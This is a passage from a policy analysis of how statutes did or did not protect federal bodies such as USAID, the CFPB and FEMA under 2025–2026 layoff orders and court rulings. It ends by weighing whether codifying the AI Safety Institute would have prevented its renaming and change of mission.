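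Two weeks later the same court let the recipients try again on different legal grounds. About half of the $30 billion at stake was due to expire on September 30, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Keeps Fight Alive Over Trump Foreign Aid Block* (2025). Ali ruled for the recipients in early September, finding that withholding the money violated the Administrative Procedure Act and that the government had "given no justification" for ignoring Congress's spending laws. The Supreme Court then let the administration withhold the funds it had proposed to cancel.

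The recipients filed a new version of their complaint in January 2026, according to Democracy Docket. By the end of that September, a judge in Washington had dismissed three claims from a suit over the mass cancellation of aid grants and contracts but let 15 others proceed, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*. Those claims may eventually bring some organizations money, but they are about grants and contracts, so winning them would not by itself rebuild the agency.

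### What legally remains

USAID probably still exists in law. Members of Congress introduced two bills in 2025 to abolish it and another to bar the use of federal funds to eliminate it. None had passed by September 2025, and there is no sign that Congress has abolished or restored the agency since. The House committee's spending bill for fiscal 2026 did not mention USAID and gave its former accounts directly to the State Department.

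Other laws still assign work to the agency or its administrator. One describes USAID as the agency that should be mainly responsible for helping orphans and other vulnerable children in developing countries. Another, in effect until October 2029, "authorize[s] and encourage[s]" the administrator to support work against malnutrition. A future administration could cite these laws as a reason to rebuild the agency, but words like "should" and "encourage" would give a court little to enforce.

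People can also still sue the agency by name. In late 2026, while the State Department ran what was left of USAID's programs, the administration relaunched the USAID website and used it to discredit the agency's past work. It published internal emails and chat logs there, some of which identified employees and foreign partners. Former staff, two unions and a Russian democracy group asked a court to stop the releases on December 4, in *USAID Alumni Association v. USAID*. Two days later the judge blocked further releases, finding that publishing the personal information was probably illegal, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration from Publishing Sensitive USAID Materials*.

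### Why speed mattered

By the time Chuang ruled in March 2025 that the shutdown was probably unconstitutional, most of USAID's programs had already ended. GPB reported that the agency was down to a couple of hundred people, though that figure probably leaves out the many employees on paid leave. His order could restore email accounts but not reopen clinics that had closed or bring back local partners that had dismissed their workers.

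The rules for emergency orders also favored the administration. Judges ask whether a harm is irreparable, and they usually treat a lost job as something that back pay or reinstatement can fix. That is reasonable for one employee, but when thousands lose their jobs at once, their agency also loses the ability to do its work, which back pay years later does not restore.

The unions warned that USAID would have "long since ceased to exist" by the time the employment boards finished. Nichols answered that the boards might still be able to reinstate people, because Congress had not abolished the agency and might never do so. He thus treated the agency's legal existence, which the unions were trying to defend, as a reason to think that their case could wait. He also held that delay and expense alone were not enough to let the unions skip the boards.

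Courts can act faster when a plaintiff identifies a single irreversible act. In March 2025 the unions said that USAID was destroying records, and Nichols ordered a halt the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. The December 2026 order on the website took two days. The shutdown itself consisted of thousands of leave notices and grant cancellations, so judges had no comparable act to stop.

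Speed would have mattered less if Congress had objected. The committees could have demanded real consultation in February, and Congress could have written staffing or program requirements into the March spending law. Instead, Congress continued the funding without requiring the administration to rebuild the agency, and four months later it canceled part of the money.

If the unions win their appeal, the case will most likely go back to Nichols for a first decision on whether the shutdown was legal. USAID's last scheduled layoffs took effect in September 2025. A judge who ruled for the unions would have to decide how to restore an agency that once had more than 60 overseas missions, and Congress would probably need to fund the restoration.

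## What the statutes did and did not protect

Congress wrote eight of the ten bodies in this table into law, though one of those laws had expired by January 2025. The fourth column uses the seven features from the Battery Safety Office example.

| Body | How it began | Codified | Features the statute fixed | What happened to it | What survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Departmental directorate, 2007 | 2018 | Existence, name, duties, leadership, a narrow limit on reorganization | Lost almost a third of its staff | The agency, smaller |
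| Minority Business Development Agency | Executive order, 1969 | 2021 | Existence, name, duties, leadership, required offices, money (authorized to 2025) | Department removed all staff from their posts | The agency, after a court order |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | White House program, 2012 | 2017 | Existence, name, duties, leadership | Recruiting effort went to newer teams | The program, at an uncertain size |
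| FedRAMP | Budget office memo, 2011 | 2022 | Existence, name, duties, end date | New review process | The program, short of staff |
| Global Engagement Center | Executive order, 2016 | 2016 | Existence, name, duties, leadership, optional money, end date | Expired in December 2024; successor closed in April 2025 | Nothing |
| National Cyber Director | White House post, 2009; abolished 2018 | 2021, as a new office | Existence, name, duties, leadership | Helped shape the administration's AI policy | The office |
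| Pandemic office | White House directorate; merged 2018 | 2022, as a new office | Existence, name, duties, leadership | Stood empty for about a year | The office, with one official or none |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | Executive order, 1961 | 1998 | Existence, name, leadership | Programs ended and almost all staff dismissed | Probably its legal existence |
| US Digital Service | White House office, 2014 | Never | None | Renamed, moved and given a new mission | A smaller team, mostly new |
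| 18F | General Services Administration team, 2014 | Never | None | Abolished | Nothing |

Officials complied with the clauses on existence and name in that they did not formally abolish or rename any of the seven bodies whose statutes were still in force in 2025. Even for USAID, the administration told Congress it would propose a law to authorize abolishing the agency.

Staff had far less protection. None of the eight statutes sets a minimum number of employees. The duties written into the statutes made up for this only at the Minority Business Development Agency, where the duties were specific and states could show they had lost money.

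### How Executive Order 14210 chose its targets

Ordinary federal layoff rules apply in the same way whether or not a statute requires an office. An agency that cuts some of the jobs in a unit ranks the employees by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. Management decides which unit to cut before this ranking, and the rules put few limits on that decision.

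Executive Order 14210, which President Trump signed on February 11, 2025, gave managers a criterion for that earlier decision. *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, directs agency heads to prepare "large-scale reductions in force". It prioritizes "offices that perform functions not mandated by statute or other law" for these cuts, along with diversity programs and anything the administration had already suspended or closed. It also prioritizes employees whose functions no law requires and whom their agency does not normally treat as essential during a government shutdown.

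This test depends mainly on an office's functions. If a statute gives a duty to a secretary and an uncodified office carries it out, the office can argue that it should be cut later. An office that Congress established could still have projects cut early if no law requires them.

Section 3(e) gave agency heads 30 days to submit a report identifying the statutes that establish their agency, or its parts, "as statutorily required entities". The report also had to discuss whether to eliminate or consolidate any of them, so even an office required by statute could still be proposed for elimination or consolidation. On February 26, the White House budget and personnel offices issued a memorandum calling for "maximum elimination of functions that are not statutorily mandated".

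The order exempted work on public safety, immigration enforcement and law enforcement, and let agency heads exempt positions they needed for national security. It also did not cover the Executive Office of the President, so it did not apply to the Digital Service, the cyber office or the pandemic office. Its test therefore does not explain why those three offices had different outcomes.

The order worked as written at 18F, but offices written into law were not safe, even though they were a lower priority for cuts. Congress established the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies workplace hazards, in a 1970 law. The government planned to cut about 93 percent of the institute's employees, according to evidence in the lawsuit over the order.

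### Two interim orders from the Supreme Court

Unions, nonprofits and local governments brought that lawsuit in California, and the Commerce Department is one of the defendants, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is one of the plaintiffs. In May 2025 Judge Susan Illston issued a preliminary injunction that stopped agencies from carrying out layoffs and reorganizations under the order.

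On July 8, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the injunction while the appeal continued. The majority thought the government would probably succeed in showing that the order and memorandum were lawful. It expressed "no view on the legality" of any agency's plan, because Illston had not ruled on the plans.

The distinction explains why Justice Sotomayor, who usually dissents in such cases, joined the majority. She wrote that a president cannot restructure agencies in ways that conflict with Congress's requirements, but that this order directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". An instruction to plan lawful layoffs is probably lawful, regardless of what the plans contain.

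Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the Court had misjudged the facts. The government had described the cuts as ordinary staffing decisions, but Illston had reviewed 68 sworn statements from the plaintiffs and one from the government, and concluded that the agencies were attempting a reorganization. Jackson added that every reorganization law since 1932 had given Congress a say before a plan took effect. Both sides agreed that the president could not reorganize the executive branch alone, but they disagreed about when layoffs become large enough to count as a reorganization, and the Court has not answered that question.

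Six days later the Court issued an even less informative order about the Department of Education, whose statute limits reorganization unusually strictly. The secretary may not abolish units that the department's founding law established, and may discontinue certain others only after giving Congress 90 days' notice and an explanation.

In March 2025 Education Secretary Linda McMahon announced cuts that would shrink her department from 4,133 employees to 2,183. The cuts left two people in the Office of English Language Acquisition, which Congress had put in charge of bilingual education programs, and one of the two was about to retire. The department had asked some units to list the tasks the law required of them, but the lists were due two days after the layoffs. A district judge ordered the department to reinstate the laid-off employees.

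The Supreme Court suspended that order on July 14 in *McMahon v. New York* (2025) and gave no reasons. The majority may have thought that the states lacked standing, that the dispute belonged before the federal employment boards, or that deep layoffs are lawful as long as the department still exists. Only the last reason would affect how much a statute protects an agency. Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, wrote in dissent that the ruling lets a president undo a law by dismissing the employees who carry it out.

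Neither order is a final decision on the law. But the Education Department could carry out its layoffs while the case continued, so, as at USAID, a later ruling for the plaintiffs would have to undo layoffs already made. By contrast, in the California case, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) reports that agencies rescinded thousands of layoffs after Illston's first orders and never carried out most of them, even after the Supreme Court intervened.

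### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress, not a president, created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in a 2010 law. Its acting director, Russell Vought, initially planned to cut about 90 percent of its employees. Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington issued a preliminary injunction against mass layoffs. She thought the plaintiffs would probably show that the administration could not in effect eliminate an agency Congress had directed to exist.

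A three-judge appeals panel overturned the injunction on August 15, 2025. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB* (2025) explains that the panel sent most of the employees' claims to the civil service system and found that the rest involved no final decision a court could review. The Justice Department made much the same argument about the Minority Business Development Agency. But in December 2025 the full appeals court vacated the panel's judgment, so it no longer binds other courts.

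The bureau then proposed a milder plan. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026), the plan would keep about 556 employees, which the bureau considered enough for its statutory work. The bureau's workforce had already fallen from about 1,723 to about 1,174. The injunction stopped mass layoffs, but the workforce still shrank by almost a third, about the same share as at CISA.

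On June 19, 2026, the full appeals court refused to let the new plan start immediately. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) called the decision a setback for the White House. The court asked Judge Jackson to decide first whether the plan and other recent events justified changing the injunction. It did not decide how far a president can shrink an agency without Congress.

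The bureau and its employees' union then settled the immediate dispute without answering the question. They agreed to put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director, as Berry (2026) reported in July in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*. Under this agreement, the bureau's leadership clause has the odd side effect of protecting employees for as long as there is no permanent director.

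The funding clause has done better in court. The 2010 law lets the bureau draw its funds from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote by Congress. The administration tried to stop that funding in 2025. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that a federal judge found the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional, and that two other judges had ruled similarly. None of the bodies in the table has permanent funding of this kind.

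### FEMA and the layoff bans in spending laws

President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) through a reorganization plan in 1978 and, as *Mich. v. Noem* (2026) recounts, an executive order in 1979. Congress gave it a detailed statute in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina.

In the same California case that reached the Supreme Court in 2025, Illston ruled on September 11, 2026, that a plan to cut FEMA's staff by about half was unlawful. The Supreme Court had left open whether individual agencies' plans were lawful. The Department of Homeland Security had taken over FEMA's staffing decisions and directed the cuts. Illston also penalized the government because officials had deleted messages about the cuts. By early October the two sides were negotiating a remedy.

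The unions argued in their AFGE brief that the 2006 law prohibits the department from impairing FEMA's ability to perform its missions, a protection CISA lacked. A rule like that covers cuts that leave an agency open but too weak to do its job. The Education Department's limit concerns abolishing, altering or discontinuing units, so a secretary can more easily argue that layoffs alone do not break it. One trial court's ruling is weak evidence, and the government could still appeal, but FEMA's clause comes closer than any other in the table to a legal barrier against disabling an agency without closing it.

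Congress has also protected jobs directly, for a few months at a time. The spending law of November 12, 2025, paused further layoffs through January 30, 2026, and Illston enforced it in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Reductions in Force*. The pause protected employees of uncodified offices and agencies with statutes equally, but its effect on earlier layoffs was limited. In January, Illston let earlier State Department layoff notices stand, calling the decision "a very close call", according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says* (2026).

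In 2026, unions made a similar argument against the Agriculture Department's plan to move Washington staff to regional hubs and close or shrink some offices. They said the current spending law barred these changes without Congress's approval. On October 2, a judge extended a pause on the relocation deadlines but had not yet ruled on the argument.

### Removing the head of an agency

The most important final decision in this period was about agency heads. For ninety years, Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) to create commissions whose members the president could remove only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court overruled it 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the Court held that the law limiting the president's power to remove FTC commissioners was unconstitutional.

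The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses some of that power must answer to the president, who can remove them. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the reasoning will apply to dozens of similar boards.

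The Federal Reserve is the exception so far. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors, citing the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrow ruling, in which the Court faulted the administration for dismissing a governor without letting her argue her case.

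No statute in the table gives its agency's head this kind of protection, so *Slaughter* took none away, but it does limit what Congress could add. The Court left open whether a president can directly remove an "inferior officer", an official who works under another officer and whom a department head may appoint. Older cases let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers. The heads of many small offices inside departments are inferior officers, and the law on their job security is now quite uncertain.

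Congress can still require Senate confirmation and prescribe how an agency does its work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general rules of procedure. A law could, for example, bar a commission from acting without a quorum. That would limit what a president can do with a half-empty commission, but vacancies could also stop it from working at all.

### What the statistical studies found

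In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), the political scientists William Howell and David Lewis analyzed 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995, far more than the ten in the table. Agencies that presidents and their appointees created by executive action were significantly less insulated from presidential control than agencies that Congress created by law. They had fewer features such as independence from the departments or fixed terms for their leaders. Presidents also created more agencies on their own when Congress found it harder to pass laws.

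In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis followed the government agencies created from 1946 to 1997 and found that 62 percent had ended. Many people had believed that agencies almost never ended, partly because Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that 148 of 175 federal organizations from 1923 still existed fifty years later.

Lewis used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an agency that exists at the start of a period will end during it, and how circumstances change that chance. Political turnover raised the risk because it could bring an agency's opponents to power. In a 2004 article, he found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer.

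These results suggest that offices created by executive action should be shorter-lived. But codifying an office later does not necessarily insulate it. FedRAMP's statute left the program under the same agency head and the same White House budget office. *Slaughter* has also now removed the legal force of some of the insulation these agencies had, so the old estimates may overstate what Congress can achieve today.

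*Political Learning from Rare Events*, by Daniel Carpenter and Lewis (2004), examines how the risk changes as an agency ages. In its model, politicians judge an agency by its conspicuous failures, which are rare and occur at random. If failures occur an average of λ times a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). A bad agency that fails once every five years on average (λ = 0.2) has a 67 percent chance of a clean record after two years, but only 5 percent after fifteen.

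A clean record is therefore good evidence that an agency works only if the record is long, and politicians have reason to wait before closing an agency. The model predicts that the risk of termination will rise at first and then fall, and the data on agencies created after 1946 fit that pattern. However, age offered little protection in 2025. USAID was 63 years old, and officials closed it without waiting for a new failure.

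In *After Enactment*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and Howell (2010) studied programs rather than agencies, tracking the spending and termination of federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to shrink or end when the party balance in Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had enacted them. These programs had a basis in law, so the result is a reason not to treat codification as permanent.

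The 2025 cases fit this account only in part. Democratic majorities passed the laws for the Minority Business Development Agency and the pandemic office, and both offices suffered under Trump. But a Democratic Congress also codified FedRAMP, which did fairly well. CISA fits worst, because a Republican Congress passed its statute and Trump signed it before he turned against the agency. The current president's opinion of an office seems to be a better guide to how it fares than the party that enacted its statute.

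In *Empirical Evidence of Ideological Targeting in Federal Layoffs* (2025), an early analysis, the political scientist Adam Bonica compared the first rounds of layoffs that year with ratings of agencies' political leanings from a survey of federal executives. He found that agencies with a liberal reputation were significantly more likely to face cuts. The finding leaves open whether a statute helped an agency that the administration disliked.

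To test whether codification itself protected offices from the cuts, a researcher would need a list of offices with and without statutes, including small ones inside departments, and their staffing before and after. The reports that agency heads owed the White House under section 3(e) would supply much of the list. The government has been reluctant to share related documents, and in the California lawsuit it refused to disclose its reorganization plans, except for four that Illston read in private.

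### Would the codified offices have lasted anyway?

Even a complete list would not show whether statutes protect offices, because Congress chooses which offices to codify. Suppose there are 50 popular offices and 50 unpopular ones, and that codification has no effect on survival. Over ten years, 90 percent of the popular offices and 40 percent of the unpopular ones survive. If Congress codifies 40 of the popular offices and 10 of the unpopular ones, 80 percent of the codified offices will survive, compared with 50 percent of the rest.

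Of the 50 codified offices, 40 (80 percent) will survive, compared with 25 (50 percent) of the 50 others. Popularity accounts for the entire gap of 30 percentage points, but someone comparing the two groups might credit the statutes.

The bias in a simple comparison can also make statutes look weaker than they are. Congress sometimes codifies an office because it fears for the office's future, as it did with the offices for cybersecurity and pandemics after the 2018 changes in the White House, and such offices may then do badly. The Global Engagement Center closed because of its sunset clause, so it would be wrong to blame codification in general.

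A better comparison would be between offices whose codification bills narrowly passed and offices whose bills narrowly failed, since the two groups probably had similar support. The ten bodies here don't allow that comparison. The Digital Service Act of 2019 failed, but it never came close to passing.

Cases where the same people faced different legal rules are more useful evidence than survival counts. The Global Engagement Center and the hub that replaced it had much the same staff and the same critics, but Secretary of State Rubio needed no act of Congress to close the hub. The Minority Business Development Agency got its employees back partly because of specific clauses in its statute, regardless of why Congress passed them. Executive Order 14210 is similar evidence because it explicitly made statutory status a criterion for layoffs.

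The USAID case limits the conclusions this evidence can support. USAID had a statute and decades of funding, but its opponents in the administration wanted it gone badly enough to accept the legal risk.

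## Would a statute have stopped the change to the AI Safety Institute?

Transformer argued in July 2026 that codifying the center at NIST would "make sure it can't be easily swept away by a hostile administration". Other offices' experience supports this, since nobody formally abolished any of the seven bodies whose statutes were still in force in 2025. The institute did face a real risk, as it narrowly escaped major DOGE cuts in early 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

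But Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the institute open and within NIST, while renaming it and changing its work somewhat. To see whether a law would have stopped that, we can check each of the twelve changes from 2025 and 2026 against the wording of real bills, assuming each bill had become law by the end of 2024 and used the institute's name at that time.

### Bills from 2024 to 2026

Both chambers considered writing the institute into law in 2024. S. 4178, by Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, would have put the existing name into law by requiring an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9497 would have required a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, so Congress itself would have removed "safety" from the name. Committees approved both bills, but neither got a floor vote, and both lapsed in January 2025.

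Young and Cantwell tried again in February 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte's new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), followed in June.

| Feature | Senate bill, February 2026 | House bill, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | NIST's director "shall establish" a center in NIST | The Commerce secretary "shall establish" a center in NIST |
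| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Duties | 17 functions, mostly testing methods and voluntary guidelines | Seven duties, including evaluations of US and foreign models, plus a catch-all |
| Leadership | No separate director for the center | A director with relevant experience, whom the secretary appoints; no term |
| Money | None for the center | Authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032 |
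| Limits on reorganization | None, apart from the center's place in NIST | None, apart from the center's place in NIST |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment |

Both bills order officials to "establish" a center, and neither mentions the one that already exists. CISA's 2018 act, by contrast, redesignated an existing directorate. If either bill passed, the department would presumably give the current center the new legal name, but no clause carries over its staff, testing agreements or consortium.

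The House draft was still rough in June. The first version used the center's previous name in its table of contents and assigned work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for "Standards and Innovation", apparently a mistake for "Standards and Technology", the title in the Senate bill. The June 22 substitute text, numbered H.R. 9363 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also used "Standards and Innovation".

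Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would require the secretary to establish the center and appoint its director, but would not place the center in NIST. Transformer reports that the draft would authorize $100 million and have the center license the private auditors who check AI companies. Most Democrats objected to a section overriding state AI laws, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

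Obernolte's June bill got further. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer explains that a House rule prevented the increase by barring bills from authorizing more than a ceiling the Appropriations Committee sets.

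None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. It is unclear whether the final defense bill for fiscal 2027 will include one of them. An earlier defense bill wrote a similar body, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, into law, according to Lawfare.

### The June 2026 bill and the twelve changes

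The table uses the June bill because it is the most advanced and has the most detailed clauses on leadership and publication.

| Change | Relevant wording in the bill | Effect if it had been law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump revoked the founding order | None | Left alone; the institute would no longer have needed the order |
| The first director and other staff left | Secretary "may appoint officers and employees" | Left alone |
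| Lutnick renamed the institute | "to be known as" | Legal name blocked; everyday name perhaps not |
| Lutnick narrowed the work to security | "national security risks and economic security risks" | Left alone |
| Lutnick added opposition to foreign regulation | Director may take "any other action" needed for the center's goals | Left alone |
| The administration dropped Burns after four days | Secretary "shall appoint a director" | Left alone |
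| The center had no permanent director for months | Appointment within three months of enactment | Left alone, because the deadline covers only the first director |
| The department removed the description of testing agreements | "Establish a process" for voluntary agreements | Left alone |
| The administration stopped model assessments from coming out | Director "may make any evaluation or assessment" public | Left alone for assessments; guidance protected |
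| Executive Order 14409 gave testing roles to others | Director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy | Possibly slowed |
| The center became CAISSI | "to be known as" | Legal name blocked; everyday name perhaps not |
| Officials began reporting informally to the White House | Director "may submit assessments" directly to two White House bodies | Made somewhat easier |

The bill would hardly have affected Lutnick's new instructions because the duties it sets out are much like them. Under NIST's current list, the center is to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and the bill requires evaluations of security flaws and "malign foreign activity". Both provide for voluntary agreements with companies and specifically name cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats.

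Even a very different list of duties would have set only a minimum, and the center could still have taken on other work, such as arguing against other countries' AI rules. One of the bill's general goals is continued American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation, and a director could justify many kinds of work as serving that goal.

The Senate bill would have limited Lutnick more on this point. It says the center "shall carry out" all 17 of its functions, so dropping one completely would have broken the law. The functions include coordinating with similar institutions abroad and running tests with allies, so Lutnick could not have ended the international work, though he did not end it. They also include guidance on detecting and labeling AI-generated content, which his task list does not mention.

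The June bill requires the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices, but a paragraph headed "Optional publication" lets the director choose whether to publish evaluations of particular models. The administration could therefore have lawfully done what it did in 2026, when it stopped publishing model assessments while the center went on publishing guidance.

A director who wanted to publish might also have had trouble, because the bill bars the center from releasing any information a company supplies unless the company consents. The center's own test scores may not count as company information, but much of what a reader needs to interpret them probably would. Congress would at least have received an annual report comparing American and adversary systems.

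The clause on interagency work is the most promising. It would give the director a seat in any process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes. If the bill had been in force, the center could have claimed a role in designing the testing framework under Executive Order 14409, which gave it none.

However, a place in the discussions is much less than a lead role. The president could still have put the NSA in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The bill directs the center to publish its own definition of a "covered frontier system", but the NSA would not have had to use it. A court would also be reluctant to tell a president whom to invite to a meeting.

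The same part of the bill lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This clause would have given a legal basis to some of the officials' informal reporting to the White House, though it does not put the White House in charge of the center's officials.

### What happens to a name fixed by law

Two of the twelve changes were to the institute's name, and the bills seem to offer the strongest protection against these. Five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios reported that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. The department apparently changed its mind within the week, which it could do because no law fixed the name. If S. 4178 had passed, Lutnick would have needed Congress to change the legal name.

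Trump's order on the Defense Department's name suggests how he might have made the change to the institute without Congress, even if a statute had established it. On September 5, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14347, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). The order let officials use the older name, Department of War, as a "secondary title", but left the department's statutory name in force for legal purposes until Congress changed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) gives the deputy secretary's statutory title first and notes that he also uses "Deputy Secretary of War".

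A bill to codify the order, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring the United States Department of War Act* (2025), appeared 11 days later. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that more than a year later the formal name change still needed an act of Congress. The department was already issuing its announcements as the Department of War.

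Lutnick could have tried the same thing. "AI Safety Institute" would have remained in the statute, and probably in contracts and spending laws, while the website and press releases used the new name. A law would have made the change look provisional and let the next secretary easily restore the old name, but most people might still have used the new one.

Executive Order 14434, the September 2026 order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", also defers to statutes. It applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order gives super intelligence the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers ordinary prediction software as well as the most advanced models.

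The administration wants Congress to bring the law into line with its order. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing laws. That period ended on November 28. Obernolte's June bill would instead add the abbreviation "AI" to the same definition. Giella reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted in early December that Congress would not adopt the new term except for models at or near superhuman ability.

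The State Department followed the order's distinction between legal and everyday language. An October cable extended the new term to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

The Pentagon went further with its own AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A deputy secretary ordered its creation in a December 2021 memo, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021). Another deputy secretary's memo moved it to a different part of the department in August 2025. On November 13, 2026, the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web address, according to Newsroom America's *Department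 of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

So within one department, officials could rename the AI office with an announcement but could give the department itself only a secondary title. Changing a title that Congress has fixed still requires Congress. For example, the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the fiscal 2027 defense bill includes a clause that would replace "Readiness" with "Health Affairs" in the title of an under secretary of defense.

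The Pentagon said the office's programs would continue without interruption. But Vincent found that the office's redesigned website listed only two leaders, and spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, the department's main AI system for military command. The name change coincided with a loss of public information, much as it did at NIST. A clause protecting the name would not have kept that information public.

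### How much difference would a law have made?

The best argument for a statute is that it could have lowered the risk of layoffs and made hiring easier. If DOGE had made the cuts that the institute narrowly avoided, few staff might have been left by the time Lutnick renamed it. A law requiring the institute to evaluate AI models would have made it a lower priority for layoffs under Executive Order 14210. Candidates for technical jobs might also have been more willing to join an office with a secure future. The June bill would let the secretary pay certain experts up to the vice president's salary, which could help the center compete a little better with AI companies for staff.

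The law would also have made the changes more visible. Lutnick announced the new mission in a press statement. The June bill would have required the department to describe the center's goals and priorities to two committees every year and report any gaps in its staff. A committee that wanted the earlier mission back would have had a regular occasion to ask about it and a text to compare with the secretary's instructions.

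However, the bills leave the changes that mattered most to officials' discretion. Lutnick could have redirected the work toward security, the administration could have withheld the assessments of individual models, and Trump could have relied on the NSA, all without violating the bills. MacKenzie credited the survival of the institute's core mission to support from both parties, industry and the public, and the institute had that support without a statute.

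It would also have been hard to find anyone to enforce the law in court. States won their case over the Minority Business Development Agency because they had lost grants and services. The AI Safety Institute gave voluntary tests to a few companies and published research for everyone else. A company that lost access to the tests might have a claim, but it would have little reason to sue the department that regulates its exports. A researcher who wanted broader safety work would probably lack standing.

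Money and political interest may matter more than legal status. Transformer compares the center with Britain's AI Security Institute, which has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The British body has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence in its own government.

A law like the June bill would probably not have stopped the change of June 3, 2025. Lutnick would have had to keep the legal name and continue some work on every listed duty, but he could have made the rest of his announcement almost word for word. The case for codification is much stronger if the concern is that a secretary might try to close the center.

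### Writing the 2025 mission into law

The timing of codification also matters, because Congress would now be codifying the center that Lutnick reshaped. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) explains that the new version of the Senate bill reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center. The same two senators' 2024 bill would have protected the name AI Safety Institute, but the 2026 bill would protect its replacement.

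Obernolte's June bill goes further toward security, and its first version does not contain the word "safety." Under the bill, a future secretary who wanted to restore the old name would face the same obstacle a 2024 law would have posed for Lutnick. The secretary would have to ask Congress to change the name or use the old one as a secondary title.

The duties would be easier to widen than the name. The June bill lets the director evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and supports research on reliability and on interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers. A future director could do much of the institute's original work under those provisions. But nothing would require it, and a director with a small budget would probably pay first for the security work the bill lists.

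The Great American AI Act draft is closer to the original idea of safety in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. The center would analyze reports from auditors who check how companies manage such risks, so its routine work would include the danger of losing control of AI. Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks," by contrast, were all forms of misuse or attack.

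Supporters of the earlier mission could reasonably vote for the June bill anyway. The center has the 2025 mission whether or not Congress acts, and amending its statute later would be easier than rebuilding the center after it had closed. The five-year sunset would also force Congress to decide whether to renew the section. If the bill became law in December 2026, the whole section would end in December 2031, 11 months before a presidential election. The Global Engagement Center expired at a worse time, just after an election.

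### Clauses that would have bound the secretary

A law meant to prevent the changes of 2025 and 2026 would need clauses that none of these bills contain. The model clauses below are written as if Congress had passed them in 2024.

| Subject | Model clause | Cost in flexibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and continuity | "The AI Safety Institute shall continue with its staff, agreements and records. No official publication shall use another name for it." | Only Congress could replace an outdated name |
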